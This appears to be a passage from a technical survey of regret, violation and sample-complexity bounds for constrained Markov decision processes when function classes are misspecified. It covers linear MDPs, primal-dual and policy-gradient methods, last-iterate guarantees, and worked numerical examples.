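Later work has refined the bounds for the exact case but not the dependence on ω. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) applies tightening to problems where policies are scored by their long-run average reward. It uses a cap of 8/ξ and a margin of εξ/32, which is again proportional to both the accuracy and the slack. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, drop the simulator and obtain matching rates for a finite table of states. They too need a loosened threshold to remove ξ from the bound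 that allows small violations, and they leave function approximation to future research. Both papers treat finite problems in which a table represents every value exactly, so neither has a term for ω. The bounds of Tian and colleagues appear to be the only ones in this line of work that show how a misspecified class affects the reward and the constraint when a simulator is available.

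## Guarantees for online learning: error terms that grow with every episode

Without a simulator, an online learner can collect data only by running policies from the starting state, and every episode counts towards regret and violation. If the function class misfits the problem, each episode can add a fixed loss, like the error floor in the previous section, and the total then grows in proportion to the number of episodes K.

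Most bounds with an error term that grows with every episode concern unconstrained problems, where the only loss is reward. Algorithms for constrained problems estimate utility with the same regressions, so the error accumulates in the same way in those estimates.

### Optimistic least-squares value iteration

The algorithm that Jin analyses is value iteration with a linear fit at each step and a bonus for unfamiliar actions. Before episode k, the learner works backwards from step H to step 1. At step h it has k−1 past observations, one per earlier episode, each with features φ_i, a reward r_i and a next state s′_i. It forms the targets

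y_i = r_i + max_a Q_{h+1}(s′_i, a)

and fits a weight vector w_h to them by least squares, with a small penalty on long vectors. Then it adds the bonus:

Q_h(s, a) = min{ ⟨w_h, φ(s, a)⟩ + β·u_h(s, a), H },

where u_h(s, a) = √(φ(s, a)ᵀ M_h⁻¹ φ(s, a)) and M_h = I + Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ.

u_h is the coverage measure from the previous section, now computed from the learner's own history. 1/u_h² is roughly the number of past observations in the direction of φ(s, a), so the bonus shrinks like one over the square root of that number. During the episode, the learner takes the action with the highest Q_h in each state.

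The coefficient β must be large enough that Q_h never falls below the value of the best policy. The regret in episode k is then at most V̂_k − V(π_k), the amount by which the learner overestimates the policy it runs. This is useful because running the policy produces data where the estimate is too high. A learner without the bonus could underestimate a good action, avoid it and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

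### From one Bellman step to K episodes

Jin also covers problems that are only approximately linear. At every state-action pair, the transition probabilities are within ω of a linear form in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event), and the reward is within ω of a linear function. The Bellman update of any function V of the next state with values between 0 and H is then within 2Hω of a linear function.

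Each regression target is therefore the sum of a linear function, random noise and a systematic error ε_i of size at most 2Hω. The noise averages out as data accumulate, but the systematic error need not. Suppose there is a single feature that always equals 1. The fit is then essentially the average of the targets, and if every ε_i equals 2Hω, the average is off by 2Hω after any number of episodes. Meanwhile u_h falls like 1/√k. For the bonus to keep covering an error that does not shrink, its coefficient has to grow like √k, and Jin sets

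β_k = c·H·( d·√log + ω·√(d·k) ),

where c is a constant and "log" stands for a logarithmic factor.

These errors add up over the H steps of an episode but do not multiply. The overestimate at step h is at most the sum of the expected overestimate at the next state, 2β_k·u_h, and a term of order Hω. Taking an expectation cannot enlarge an error, so each step contributes its own error once. In an approximately linear MDP, the update of every bounded function lies close to the class, whereas the estimates in the background section's two-state example diverged because the update of a function in the class could lie far from it.

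Summing over steps and episodes gives

Regret(K) ≤ Σ_k Σ_h [ 2β_k·u_h(s_h, a_h) + O(Hω) ] + Õ(H·√(HK)).

At each step h, the values of u_h over K episodes add up to at most about √(2dK) times a logarithmic factor, because every visit to an unfamiliar direction makes that direction more familiar. The ω part of β_k is at most of order Hω√(dK). Multiplying the two and summing over H steps gives order d·H²·ω·K: one √K comes from the growing bonus coefficient and the other from the sum of the u_h. The full bound is

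Regret(K) ≤ Õ( √(d³H⁴K) + d·H²·ω·K ).

The two terms are equal at K = d/ω², whatever the episode length. With 100 features and ω = 0.0001, the sampling term dominates the bound for the first 10 billion episodes. Regret over a much shorter run may appear to grow like √K even when the misfit causes a permanent loss. Total regret cannot exceed HK, so the second term is informative only if ω is below about 1/(dH), which is also 0.0001 when d = H = 100.

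### Smaller factors and larger classes

Zanette and colleagues remove a factor of √d from the error term by bounding more tightly how systematic errors affect the least-squares prediction. Jin bounds this effect at a pair with coverage u by u·√(dk) times the largest |ε_i|. Zanette and colleagues observe that the fitted values are a projection of the vector of errors, slightly shrunk by the penalty, and a projection cannot lengthen a vector. The vector has k−1 entries, so its length is at most √k times the largest |ε_i|. The effect is therefore at most u·√k times the largest |ε_i|. This inequality does not depend on their algorithm, so it would also reduce the error term in Jin's bound to √d·H²·ω·K.

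The ELEANOR algorithm needs only a low inherent Bellman error ε_BE, a weaker assumption than approximately linear transitions. Under this assumption, it can't use the usual bonus β·u_h, because adding the bonus to a linear function makes it nonlinear, and ε_BE limits the error only for updates of linear functions. The update of a function with a bonus could lie far from the linear class, and the errors could then grow exponentially over H steps.

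ELEANOR therefore keeps every estimate linear and achieves optimism by choosing the weight vectors for all H steps together to maximise the estimated value of the starting state. Each vector must stay within a certain distance of its least-squares solution, and the allowed distance includes a term √k·ε_BE for the misfit. These estimates are optimistic at the starting state but not necessarily at later ones.

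The regret bound of Zanette and colleagues in the background section applies to values of at most 1. With values up to H, and with ε_BE in the same units, it becomes

Regret(K) ≤ Õ( d·H²·√K + √d·H·ε_BE·K ).

They also prove a matching lower bound. The learner has to know ε_BE in advance, and they leave open whether the joint optimisation can be solved efficiently. For exactly linear MDPs, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reaches Õ(d·√(H³K)) with an efficient algorithm, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. This improves only the √K term, and the paper leaves misspecified nonlinear classes to future work.

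For nonlinear classes, *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) replaces the number of features with the eluder dimension, dim_E. This is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which each pair is independent of those before it. A pair is independent of earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs and still differ noticeably on this one. For linear functions of d features, dim_E is about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

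They assume that for every function V with values between 0 and H, some member of the class lies within ω of the update of V at all state-action pairs. This is stronger than approximate Bellman completeness, which restricts only the updates of functions in the class. The error term in their regret bound is

√(dim_E·H·ω)·H·K,

which grows with the square root of ω. The square root comes from their confidence region. The best function in the class has a total squared error of at most ω²·HK over the data, but the proof bounds the squared distance between the fitted function and the true update by order H·ω·HK. For small ω that is far larger.

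### Errors averaged over visited states

All these bounds use the misfit at the worst state-action pair, even if no policy reaches it. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst case with an average over the pairs a policy visits. For every policy and every bounded V, the average of the misfit's m-th power must be at most ω^m for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The resulting error term, √(dim_E·H³)·ω·K, is again proportional to ω. For linear classes they obtain d·H²·ω·K, which is Jin's term with the averaged ω. They credit Agarwal and colleagues with the first proof that Jin's algorithm tolerates such errors.

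Because the condition limits the average fourth power of the misfit, ω can be much larger than the average misfit. Suppose the misfit is 1 on a few state-action pairs and zero elsewhere, and no policy spends more than a fraction p of its steps on those pairs. The average misfit is then at most p, but the condition requires p ≤ ω⁴. If p = 0.0001, ω must be at least 0.1, which is better than the worst-case value of 1 but 1,000 times the bound on the average misfit. The condition also covers policies that the learner would never want to run. If some policy is certain to reach one of the bad pairs once per episode, then p is at least 1/H, and for H = 100, ω is at least about 0.32.

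Averaging also weakens optimism, because the learner's estimates may be too low in states with large errors. Li and Yang prove that the estimates are still high enough on average over the states that the best policy visits, which is enough for the regret bound.

The guarantees also cover learners that fit a transition model. The learner chooses the model that best predicts the value of the next state, and ω measures the average error of that prediction. The error term is then √dim_E·H·ω·K.

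The table compares the terms for a small problem with d = dim_E = 10 and H = 10. The transitions and rewards are within 0.0001 of linear everywhere, so a single Bellman update is off by about 0.001. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms and should be compared with a maximum value of 10.

| Bound | What the error measures | Error term | Loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin | transitions and rewards, worst pair | d·H²·ω·K | 0.1 |
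| Zanette and colleagues | updates of linear functions, worst pair | √d·H·ε_BE·K | 0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues | updates of all bounded functions, worst pair | √(dim_E·H·ω)·H·K | 3.2 |
| Li and Yang, value functions | updates of all bounded functions, averaged | √(dim_E·H³)·ω·K | 0.1 |
| Li and Yang, transition models | predicted next-state values, averaged | √dim_E·H·ω·K | 0.03 |

The algorithms behind these bounds need the error as an input, because it sets the size of the bonus or the confidence region. Li and Yang remove this requirement with a procedure that guesses the error. Round i uses a guess of 1/2^i and runs 4^i episodes. The procedure then compares the round's average reward with the previous round's. If the two differ by more than a constant times the current guess, the guess has probably fallen below the true error, so the procedure returns to the last stable policy and keeps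 it for all remaining episodes. The regret bound has the same order as when the error is known.

A constrained learner could not rely on this test as it stands, because two rounds can have nearly the same reward but quite different utility. The learner would have to compare both reward and utility before committing to a policy for the rest of the run.

### Errors in a transition model

A wrong transition model shifts the predicted utility of a fixed policy by an amount that a short calculation can bound. Suppose the model P̂ is within ω of the true transitions P in total variation at every state-action pair, and the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. Replacing the model's transitions by the true ones, one step at a time, gives

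V_g(π) − V̂_g(π) = Σ_h E_π[ Σ_s′ ( P_h(s′ | s_h, a_h) − P̂_h(s′ | s_h, a_h) )·V̂_{h+1}(s′) ],

where h runs from 1 to H−1 and the average is over the states that π visits in the real process. After step h there are H−h steps left, so V̂_{h+1} lies between 0 and H−h. A change of ω in the distribution of the next state therefore changes its expected value by at most ω(H−h). The sum is at most

ω·H(H−1)/2.

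With H = 100 and ω = 0.001, this bound is about 5 out of a possible 100. In the discounted setting, the corresponding bound is γω/(1−γ)², which is about 10 out of a possible 100 for γ = 0.99 and the same ω.

The bound is nearly tight. Suppose a machine earns utility 1 per step while it works, breaks with probability 0.001 after each step, and earns nothing once broken. In the learner's model the machine never breaks, so the predicted utility over 100 steps is 100, but the true expected utility is 95.2. If the threshold is b = 98, the model predicts that the learner satisfies the constraint by a margin of 2, when it actually falls short by 2.8 in every episode. After 10,000 episodes the total violation is about 28,000. Running the machine more gently might satisfy the constraint, but the model predicts no benefit from doing so.

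If the learner knew ω, it could tighten the constraint by raising the planning threshold by ωH(H−1)/2. The model may understate the safest policy's utility by the same amount, so a feasible policy is guaranteed to remain only if the slack ξ is at least ωH(H−1), or about 10 in the example.

### Constrained learning when the fit is exact

Online algorithms for CMDPs combine this kind of optimism with the multiplier from the primal-dual method. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* introduces one called OPDOP. It updates the policy and the multiplier much as in the simulator setting, with the multiplier capped at U = 2H/ξ, but first mixes a little of the uniform policy into the old policy. It then evaluates the new policy by least squares and adds a bonus to the estimates.

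The regret and the soft violation are both Õ(d·H^2.5·√T) over T = HK steps, or Õ(d·H³·√K) in terms of episodes. These bounds assume that the transition probabilities are exactly linear in known features of (s, a, s′), and that reward and utility are exactly linear in features of (s, a). This assumption neither implies Jin's linear MDP nor follows from it.

Zhou and colleagues compare this result with later ones for linear MDPs. Ghosh and colleagues bound regret and soft violation by Õ(√(d³K)), ignoring powers of H. They also obtain zero soft violation, but with a higher power of H in the regret bound. A separate paper by Ghosh and colleagues bounds hard violation at the same rate in d and K, without knowing any safe actions in advance. According to the same comparison, the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues has no violation in any episode but requires a known set of safe actions. All these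 methods use supplied features, and their bounds assume that the features fit exactly.

Zhou and colleagues' learner, which has to find the features itself, fits its transition model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. To try each action often enough, it acts at random with probability k^(−p) in round k. This gives two sequences of policies, the return policies that the algorithm computes and the execution policies that include the random actions.

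For return policies, regret and soft violation grow like K^(1/2+p), so constant exploration (p = 0) gives √K. For execution policies, the random actions add a term of order K^(1−p), which is linear in K when p = 0. Exploration alone can therefore produce an error term that grows with every episode, even with a perfect model class. Choosing p = 1/4 makes both terms of order K^(3/4). A second algorithm bounds hard violation, achieving order √K for return policies with regret of order K^(3/4). When the random actions are included, hard violation and regret are both of order K^(7/8).

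K counts rounds of queries, and each round needs a run of about 1/(1−γ) steps to reach a suitable state. The regret and violation bounds do not include these runs.

Maximum likelihood can fail badly when the class does not contain the true model, even if some model in the class is very accurate in total variation. For the machine that breaks with probability 0.001, suppose the class contains only two models, one in which it never breaks and one in which it breaks with probability 0.5. The first model is off by 0.001 and the second by 0.499. But at the first breakdown, the likelihood of the first model drops to zero, and the learner switches permanently to the second. It then predicts a utility of about 2 instead of 95.2 and concludes that almost any useful threshold is out of reach. A small ω in total variation therefore does not guarantee that such a learner's error is small. A bound for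 misspecified classes would need a different measure, such as one based on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

### Adding a misfit to the constrained bounds

Combining the unconstrained error terms with the two-player argument from the previous section suggests how a misfit would affect an algorithm like OPDOP. The calculation below is a sketch, not a theorem from the OPDOP paper.

Let E be the average amount per episode by which the misfit distorts the estimated value of a policy, for reward and for utility alike. If the transitions, reward and utility are all within ω of their linear forms, the steps above make E of order √d·H²·ω. As in the simulator setting, the multiplier scales these errors by up to 1+U. For every λ between 0 and U,

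Σ_k [ V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) ] + λ·Σ_k [ b − V_g(π_k) ] ≤ Õ(√K) + C·(1+U)·E·K,

where C is a constant. Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret. For the soft violation, the lemma from the previous section divides the right-hand side by U − λ*. With U = 2H/ξ and λ* ≤ H/ξ, the ratio (1+U)/(U−λ*) is at most 3. The terms that grow with every episode are therefore of order

(H/ξ)·E·K for the regret and E·K for the soft violation.

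In the small problem from the table, E is about 0.03, and with ξ = 1 the cap is 20. If we ignore C and the logarithms, the bound allows a reward loss of about 0.7 and a violation of about 0.07 per episode. After a million episodes, the soft violation could reach nearly 70,000.

Part of this violation comes from optimism. OPDOP adds a bonus to its utility estimates, so it overestimates how well a policy satisfies the constraint. The overestimate shrinks as data accumulate if the fit is exact, but a misfit requires the bonus to include a part that does not shrink. The multiplier stops rising once the inflated estimate reaches b, so the true utility can stay below b by about E. Removing the part that does not shrink would avoid this inflation, but the learner could then underestimate good policies and miss them.

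A learner can avoid a linear term in the soft violation if it updates the multiplier with the utility it actually receives. Suppose that the policy in each episode is within (1+λ_k)·E of the best for the combined reward r + λ_k·g, and that the multiplier has no cap. Comparing π_k with the safest policy π̄, whose utility is b + ξ, gives

V_g(π_k) − b ≥ ξ − E − (H+E)/λ_k.

If E < ξ, the right-hand side is positive whenever λ_k exceeds (H+E)/(ξ−E), so the policy then has a surplus and the multiplier falls. A single update raises the multiplier by at most ηH, where η is the step size, so it always stays below

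λ_max = (H+E)/(ξ−E) + ηH.

Each shortfall raises the multiplier by η times its size, and each surplus lowers it by at most η times its size. The total shortfall, net of surpluses, is therefore at most λ_max/η. With η = 1/√K, this bound grows like √K, even though the value estimates remain wrong by E. Variation in the received utility between episodes adds another term of order √K, up to logarithms, but no systematic error.

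The regret still has a linear term, of up to (1+λ_max)·E·K, because the learner chooses its policies using distorted estimates. As E approaches ξ, λ_max grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. In the machine example, the learner would detect the shortfall of 2.8 from the received utility within a modest number of episodes and raise the multiplier. This helps only if its estimates still show which policies have higher utility, and estimates from a model in which the machine never breaks do not.

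This feedback controls only the running total, so the hard violation can still grow linearly. Zhou and colleagues address hard violation by accepting a policy only if a lower confidence bound on its utility meets the threshold. With a misfit, that bound would need a safety margin that does not shrink as the learner collects data. If the margin exceeds ξ, no policy passes the test.

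## Guarantees for restricted policy classes, including the final policy

The algorithms in the last two sections estimate values or transitions and derive their policies from the estimates. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the parameters θ of a policy π_θ, where θ can be the weights of a neural network. When θ has far fewer entries than there are state-action pairs, the policy class leaves out most policies, possibly including π*. Bounds for these methods represent the resulting error by a quantity called ε_bias. This error adds a term to both the reward gap and the violation that does not shrink with more training, and the known bounds on this term are much worse for the final policy than for the average over training.

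### How a limited class creates a bias

A log-linear policy chooses actions with probabilities

π_θ(a|s) ∝ exp(⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩),

where φ(s, a) again consists of d features. The exponential update from the simulator setting multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η₁·Q̂(s, a)) and rescales. If the estimate Q̂ is a weighted sum ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩, this only adds η₁w to θ, and the new policy is log-linear too. True action values are rarely weighted sums of the features, so the learner follows a fitted approximation, and the misfit biases its steps.

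For example, suppose the learner makes a single decision in one of two equally likely states. The action "left" earns a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and "right" earns the reverse. If the features describe only the action, every log-linear policy behaves the same way in both states and earns 0.5 on average, although the best policy earns 1. The best fit gives both actions the value 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for each action in each state.

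A policy class can also have a bias even when it contains near-optimal policies. If "left" earns 1 in the first state and 0.2 in the second, and "right" earns nothing, a policy that nearly always goes left is close to the best. The fitted value of "left" is 0.6 in both states, an error of 0.4 in each, but every update still moves the policy toward "left". The bounds below include this error even though it is harmless.

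For general policy classes, Ding and colleagues use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy. Calculating it is a least-squares problem. The learner looks for the vector w that minimises the average of

( Q(s, a) − V(s) − ⟨w, ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)⟩ )²

over the state-action pairs that its current policy visits. For log-linear policies it can fit Q(s, a) by ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩ instead, because a term that is the same for all actions does not change the policy. The method solves this problem separately for reward and utility and moves θ in the direction w_r + λ·w_g.

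The estimation error ε_est is the amount by which the squared error of the learner's w exceeds that of the best possible w for the same distribution. The transfer error ε_bias is the mean squared error of that best w over the states that π* visits, with actions chosen uniformly at random. More samples reduce ε_est but not ε_bias.

The transfer error can be large even if the fit looks excellent on the learner's own data, because of the shift between the two distributions. Suppose the fit is off by 1 on pairs that make up 0.01% of the current policy's visits and is exact elsewhere. The mean squared error on the learner's data is then 0.0001. If these pairs make up half of the distribution that defines the transfer error, ε_bias is 0.5, which is 5,000 times as large. Ding and colleagues bound the effect by

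ε_bias ≤ ρ·ε_approx / (1−γ),

where ε_approx is the mean squared error of the best fit on the learner's own data. The ratio ρ compares the transfer distribution with the distribution from which the learner starts its runs, at the pair where they differ most. Their main theorems do not contain ρ, but only because they state the result in terms of ε_bias directly.

Enriching the policy class can lower a bound on the transfer error while the transfer error itself rises. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, argue that adding functions to a log-linear or neural softmax class lowers the transfer error, but their proof shows only that the bound can fall. It bounds the transfer error by a similar ratio times the on-policy error, then shows that a richer class can reduce the on-policy error.

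For instance, suppose the current policy visits two pairs equally often and a third pair once in a million steps, whereas π* visits only the third. The true values are 0, 0.2 and 0.1. With a single constant feature, the best fit is 0.1 everywhere, so the on-policy error is 0.01 and the transfer error is practically zero. Adding a second feature with values 0, 1 and 5 allows a nearly perfect fit on the first two pairs but raises the prediction for the third to about 1. The on-policy error then falls to nearly zero, while the transfer error rises to about 0.81.

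### Bounds for the average over training

Ding and colleagues call their algorithm NPG-PD, for natural policy gradient primal-dual. It caps the multiplier at U = 2/((1−γ)ξ) as before. For log-linear policies with A actions, they prove that after N iterations the expected average reward gap and the expected violation by the average are at most

C₃/((1−γ)⁵√N) + ((2 + 4/ξ)/(1−γ)²)·B for the reward gap,

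C₄/((1−γ)⁴√N) + ((4 + 2ξ)/(1−γ))·B for the violation,

where B = √(A·ε_bias) + √(κ·A·ε_est/(1−γ)).

C₃ and C₄ do not depend on N. An earlier analysis by the same group had a slower rate for the violation. The relative condition number κ measures how well the starting distribution covers the feature directions that matter under π*, and it multiplies only the estimation error. κ can be finite when ρ is infinite, because a few directions may describe infinitely many states.

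The square roots appear because ε_bias and ε_est are mean squares, while the performance difference lemma contains the errors themselves. The factor √A appears because the transfer error is measured with uniform actions, and a policy may put all its probability on an action that has probability only 1/A under the uniform distribution. The multiplier scales the utility error by up to U, which explains the 1/ξ term in the reward bound. The bias term for the violation is exactly (1−γ)ξ times the one for the reward, as expected from the violation lemma in the simulator section.

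With γ = 0.9, ξ = 1, four actions and a root-mean-square misfit of 0.001, ε_bias is 10⁻⁶. Even with unlimited samples and iterations, the bounds then allow a reward gap of 1.2 and a violation of 0.12, where values can be as high as 10. These bounds have √A where the bound of Tian and colleagues has √d, and they use an average error over the states that π* visits instead of the worst error anywhere.

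For general policies, the theorem requires that the gradient of log π_θ changes at a bounded rate as θ changes, and that the fitted vectors w have bounded length. The bias terms are then

((1 + 2/ξ)/(1−γ)²)·B′ for the reward gap and ((2 + ξ)/(1−γ))·B′ for the violation,

where B′ = √ε_bias + √(κ·ε_est/(1−γ)).

In this theorem the transfer error measures how well w fits Q(s, a) − V(s) on the actions that π* takes, so the factor √A disappears. The meaning of ε_bias therefore differs even between two theorems of the same paper.

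Restricting the policy class can also open a duality gap, which threatens the duality argument. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the learner with the best feasible policy overall, whether or not the class contains it. The violation lemma applies to any policy, including those the learner produces.

Tightening the constraint can remove the average violation, as in the simulator setting. For a target accuracy ε, this requires ε_est and ε_bias to be at most of order ε². At ε = 0.1, the limit on each is 0.01, up to constants.

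### Why the average says little about the deployed policy

Consider a single decision between two actions, one with reward 1 and utility 0, the other with reward 0 and utility 1, where expected utility must be at least b = 0.5. The best feasible policy picks each action half the time. The combined reward is higher for the first action when the multiplier is below 1 and for the second when it is above 1, and all policies tie when it is exactly 1. A primal-dual method can therefore swing between the two actions. The mixture of its policies may meet the threshold almost exactly even though many of them fall short by nearly 0.5, and training may stop at one of these.

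In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show such oscillations for NPG-PD in a small grid world. They point out that practitioners usually deploy the final policy, because a mixture requires storing every policy from training. Drawing one policy from the mixture and keeping it doesn't help, because the guarantee holds only on average over the draw. A user who redraws in every episode gets the guaranteed average in the long run, but not in each episode.

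In theory, a single policy can reproduce the mixture's values by choosing each action in each state as often as the mixture does when it visits that state. Ding and colleagues use the fact that such a policy exists in their proof. To run it, the learner would need to know how often each stored policy visits each state, and the policy may not belong to the restricted class.

### How small the bias must be for the final policy

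Guarantees for the final policy usually rely on regularisation, which means adding terms to the Lagrangian that give it a single, stable solution. Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, add a term for the policy and another for the multiplier. They prove that the final policy's reward gap and violation are both of order

ε + ε_bias^(1/6).

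Their ε_bias is based on a mean squared error, as in NPG-PD, but the bias term in the final-policy guarantee scales as ε_bias^(1/6), compared with ε_bias^(1/2) in the average guarantee. Ignoring constants, ε_bias = 0.0001 gives a bias term of about 0.22 for the final policy and 0.01 for the average. Keeping the bias term to 0.1 requires an ε_bias of at most 0.000001 for the final policy and 0.01 for the average.

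Mondal and Aggarwal also report that the number of samples grows only as 1/ε² when ε is below ε_bias^(1/6), compared with 1/ε⁴ for a class without bias. In that range, however, the bias term already exceeds ε, so additional samples barely improve the guarantee.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare how small ε_bias must be for various methods to guarantee an ε-accurate final policy. The table gives these conditions and the number of policy gradient evaluations, omitting constants and logarithms. RPG-PD comes from a 2023 paper by Ding, Wei and colleagues.

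| Method | Condition on ε_bias | At ε = 0.1 | Gradient evaluations at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian, Lu and colleagues | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| RPG-PD | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1,000,000 |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | ε⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 |
| Regularised primal-dual, Lu and colleagues | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | about 3,200 |

The augmented Lagrangian method adds a quadratic penalty for violations and solves a new policy problem in each iteration. The analysis requires the solution in iteration t to be within order 1/t² of the best. An ε-accurate final policy takes about 1/ε² iterations, so the last problem must be solved to within order ε⁴ (0.0001 when ε = 0.1), which may not be possible with a restricted policy class.

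### Where the fourth power comes from

The regularised primal-dual method of Lu and colleagues adds τ times the entropy of the policy's action choice to the reward at every step. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. In the example with two actions, the best regularised policy picks the safe action with probability

1 / (1 + exp((1−λ)/τ)).

At λ = 1 this probability is exactly 0.5, and the policy changes smoothly with λ. But when τ is small, the probability is sensitive to errors in λ. If λ is too low by 0.01, the probability drops by about 0.025 for τ = 0.1 and by 0.23 for τ = 0.01. A large τ distorts the problem, because the entropy bonus can be as large as τ·ln A/(1−γ). The method therefore sets τ in proportion to ε, and errors grow by a factor of 1/τ.

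The multiplier gets its own regularisation, with strength μ and step size β:

λ ← the allowed value nearest to (1−βμ)·λ − β·(V_g(π) − b).

The factor 1−βμ gradually reduces the effect of old errors on the multiplier. As a result, a constant error x in the measured utility shifts the multiplier by at most 2x/μ, however long training lasts. This regularisation can itself cause a violation of order μ, so μ must also be proportional to ε.

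To improve the policy, the learner fits its action values by ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩ and makes the new policy proportional to exp(⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩/τ). NPG-PD fits w to the pairs that the current policy visits, which is why the transfer error matters there. Lu and colleagues instead fit w on a fixed core set of at most d(d+1)/2 pairs, which depends only on the features. They define ε_bias as the largest error of the best linear fit over all state-action pairs. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as in the simulator setting, the error of the fitted values is then at most

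ε_C = (1+√d)·ε_bias,

apart from the error of solving the least-squares problem. No distribution ratio appears, but the learner must be able to evaluate the policy at every pair in the core set. Some later lines of the proof print √ε_bias in place of ε_bias; the derivation supports the version without the root.

Each change of λ also changes the best regularised policy, so the learner chases a moving target. Let D be the largest difference between the logarithms of the current policy's action probabilities and the target's. For one constraint and one policy update per multiplier step, Lu and colleagues show that

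D_next ≤ (γ/(1−γ))·(drift + D)² + 4ε_C/(τ(1−γ)²),

where the drift, the movement of the target, is proportional to β/τ. With γ = 0.9 the factor in front of the square is 9, so the squared term shrinks only if D and the drift are well below 1/9. The learner therefore starts from a policy that nearly solves the first problem and takes small multiplier steps. The squared term then becomes negligible, and D settles near 4ε_C/(τ(1−γ)²).

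This remaining distance passes through two more stages. It distorts the utility that the multiplier update receives, and the multiplier converts this into an error larger by a factor of order 1/μ. At the end, the learner solves the regularised problem for the last multiplier to obtain one policy to deploy. That policy's utility is sensitive to the multiplier by another factor of 1/τ. The violation due to the misfit is therefore of order

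ε_C / (μ·τ²) = ε_C/ε³ when μ = τ = ε.

It stays below ε if ε_C is at most of order ε⁴.

For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the factor 1+√d lowers the limit on ε_bias from 10⁻⁴ to about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The constants matter far more than this factor. Multiplying the constants from the individual steps gives 8A/(μτ²(1−γ)⁷), again for one constraint. With γ = 0.9 and two actions, the product is 1.6 × 10¹¹, so ε_C would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

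### Why the exponents are hard to compare

All the conditions in the table are sufficient but not necessary, and Lu and colleagues' results show how much such conditions depend on the proof. For a version that solves each policy problem almost completely before changing the multiplier, Lu and colleagues require ε_bias to be of order ε⁸, even though this version tracks its target more closely. The proof for this version bounds the error in the measured utility by the square root of the policy's suboptimality, which doubles the exponent.

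The conditions also apply to different measures of error. Mondal and Aggarwal's condition ε⁶ applies to a mean square, so it corresponds to a typical error of ε³, or 0.001 at ε = 0.1. Lu and colleagues' condition ε⁴ applies to the largest error, which must stay below 0.0001 at the same ε, even before accounting for the factor √d. Lu and colleagues' condition therefore requires a better fit, despite its smaller exponent. They place RPG-PD in the same framework as NPG-PD. If RPG-PD's ε_bias is also a mean square, ε⁸ corresponds to a typical error of ε⁴, the same power as in Lu and colleagues' condition.

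Mondal and Aggarwal rely on a weaker condition, but they fit w under the current policy, so distribution shift can inflate their bias. They also treat only one constraint, and according to Lu and colleagues they assume a non-degenerate Fisher matrix, which means that moving θ in any direction must change the policy by some minimum amount. Log-linear policies do not satisfy this assumption, because their action probabilities hardly respond to θ when the policy is nearly deterministic.

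Entropy regularisation can add further approximation error. Lu and colleagues' ε_bias is defined for action values that include the future entropy bonus, for the combined reward at every multiplier the algorithm uses. In an exactly linear MDP, these values are still linear in the features. Under Tian and colleagues' weaker assumption that the reward and utility values of every policy are linear, the entropy part need not be. If the features approximate that part with error x, ε_bias can be as large as τx, so x would have to be of order ε³.

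### Neural networks

CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, was an early method with a guarantee for neural networks. It works without a multiplier. The learner takes a step to improve the reward if the estimated utility is at least b − t, for some tolerance t, and a step to improve the utility otherwise. It returns a policy chosen at random from those at which it took a reward step. For two-layer networks, the bound contains an error term that shrinks as the network widens.

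The following sketch uses the tools from the simulator setting to show how such an error affects reward and utility. Let e bound the error of all value estimates, and suppose the exponential policy update runs long enough that only e matters. The average shortfall relative to π*, measured in reward on reward steps and in utility on utility steps, is then at most 2e/(1−γ). On every utility step the true utility is below b − t + e, so the shortfall is more than t − e. Setting t = e + 4e/(1−γ) makes t − e twice the bound on the average shortfall. If at least half the steps are utility steps, they alone contribute at least 2e/(1−γ) to the average, so the average reward gap on the reward steps cannot be positive. Otherwise more than half are reward steps, and their average gap is at most 4e/(1−γ). The utility on any reward step is at least b − t − e.

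For γ = 0.9, the reward gap is at most 40e and the violation at most 42e. For the primal-dual method with ξ = 1, the corresponding bounds were 630e and, by the violation lemma, 63e. The CRPO bounds do not contain ξ. The violation bound holds for every policy that the learner may return, while the reward guarantee holds only on average over those policies. However, the learner must know a bound on e to set t. If t is too small, the learner may keep trying to improve the utility and never take a reward step.

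Part of the error e remains however wide the network is, unless an infinitely wide network of the same kind can represent the true values.

More recent analyses cover neural policies as one case of general parametrisation. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) analyses an actor-critic method, which improves the policy (the actor) using a learned value function (the critic). Over T steps, the reward gap and the violation shrink like 1/√T if the algorithm is given the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state stops affecting the process. Otherwise, the rate is 1/T^(0.5−x) for a chosen x > 0, once T exceeds the mixing time to the power 2/x. For x = 0.1 and a mixing time of 10, that threshold is of order 10²⁰ steps.

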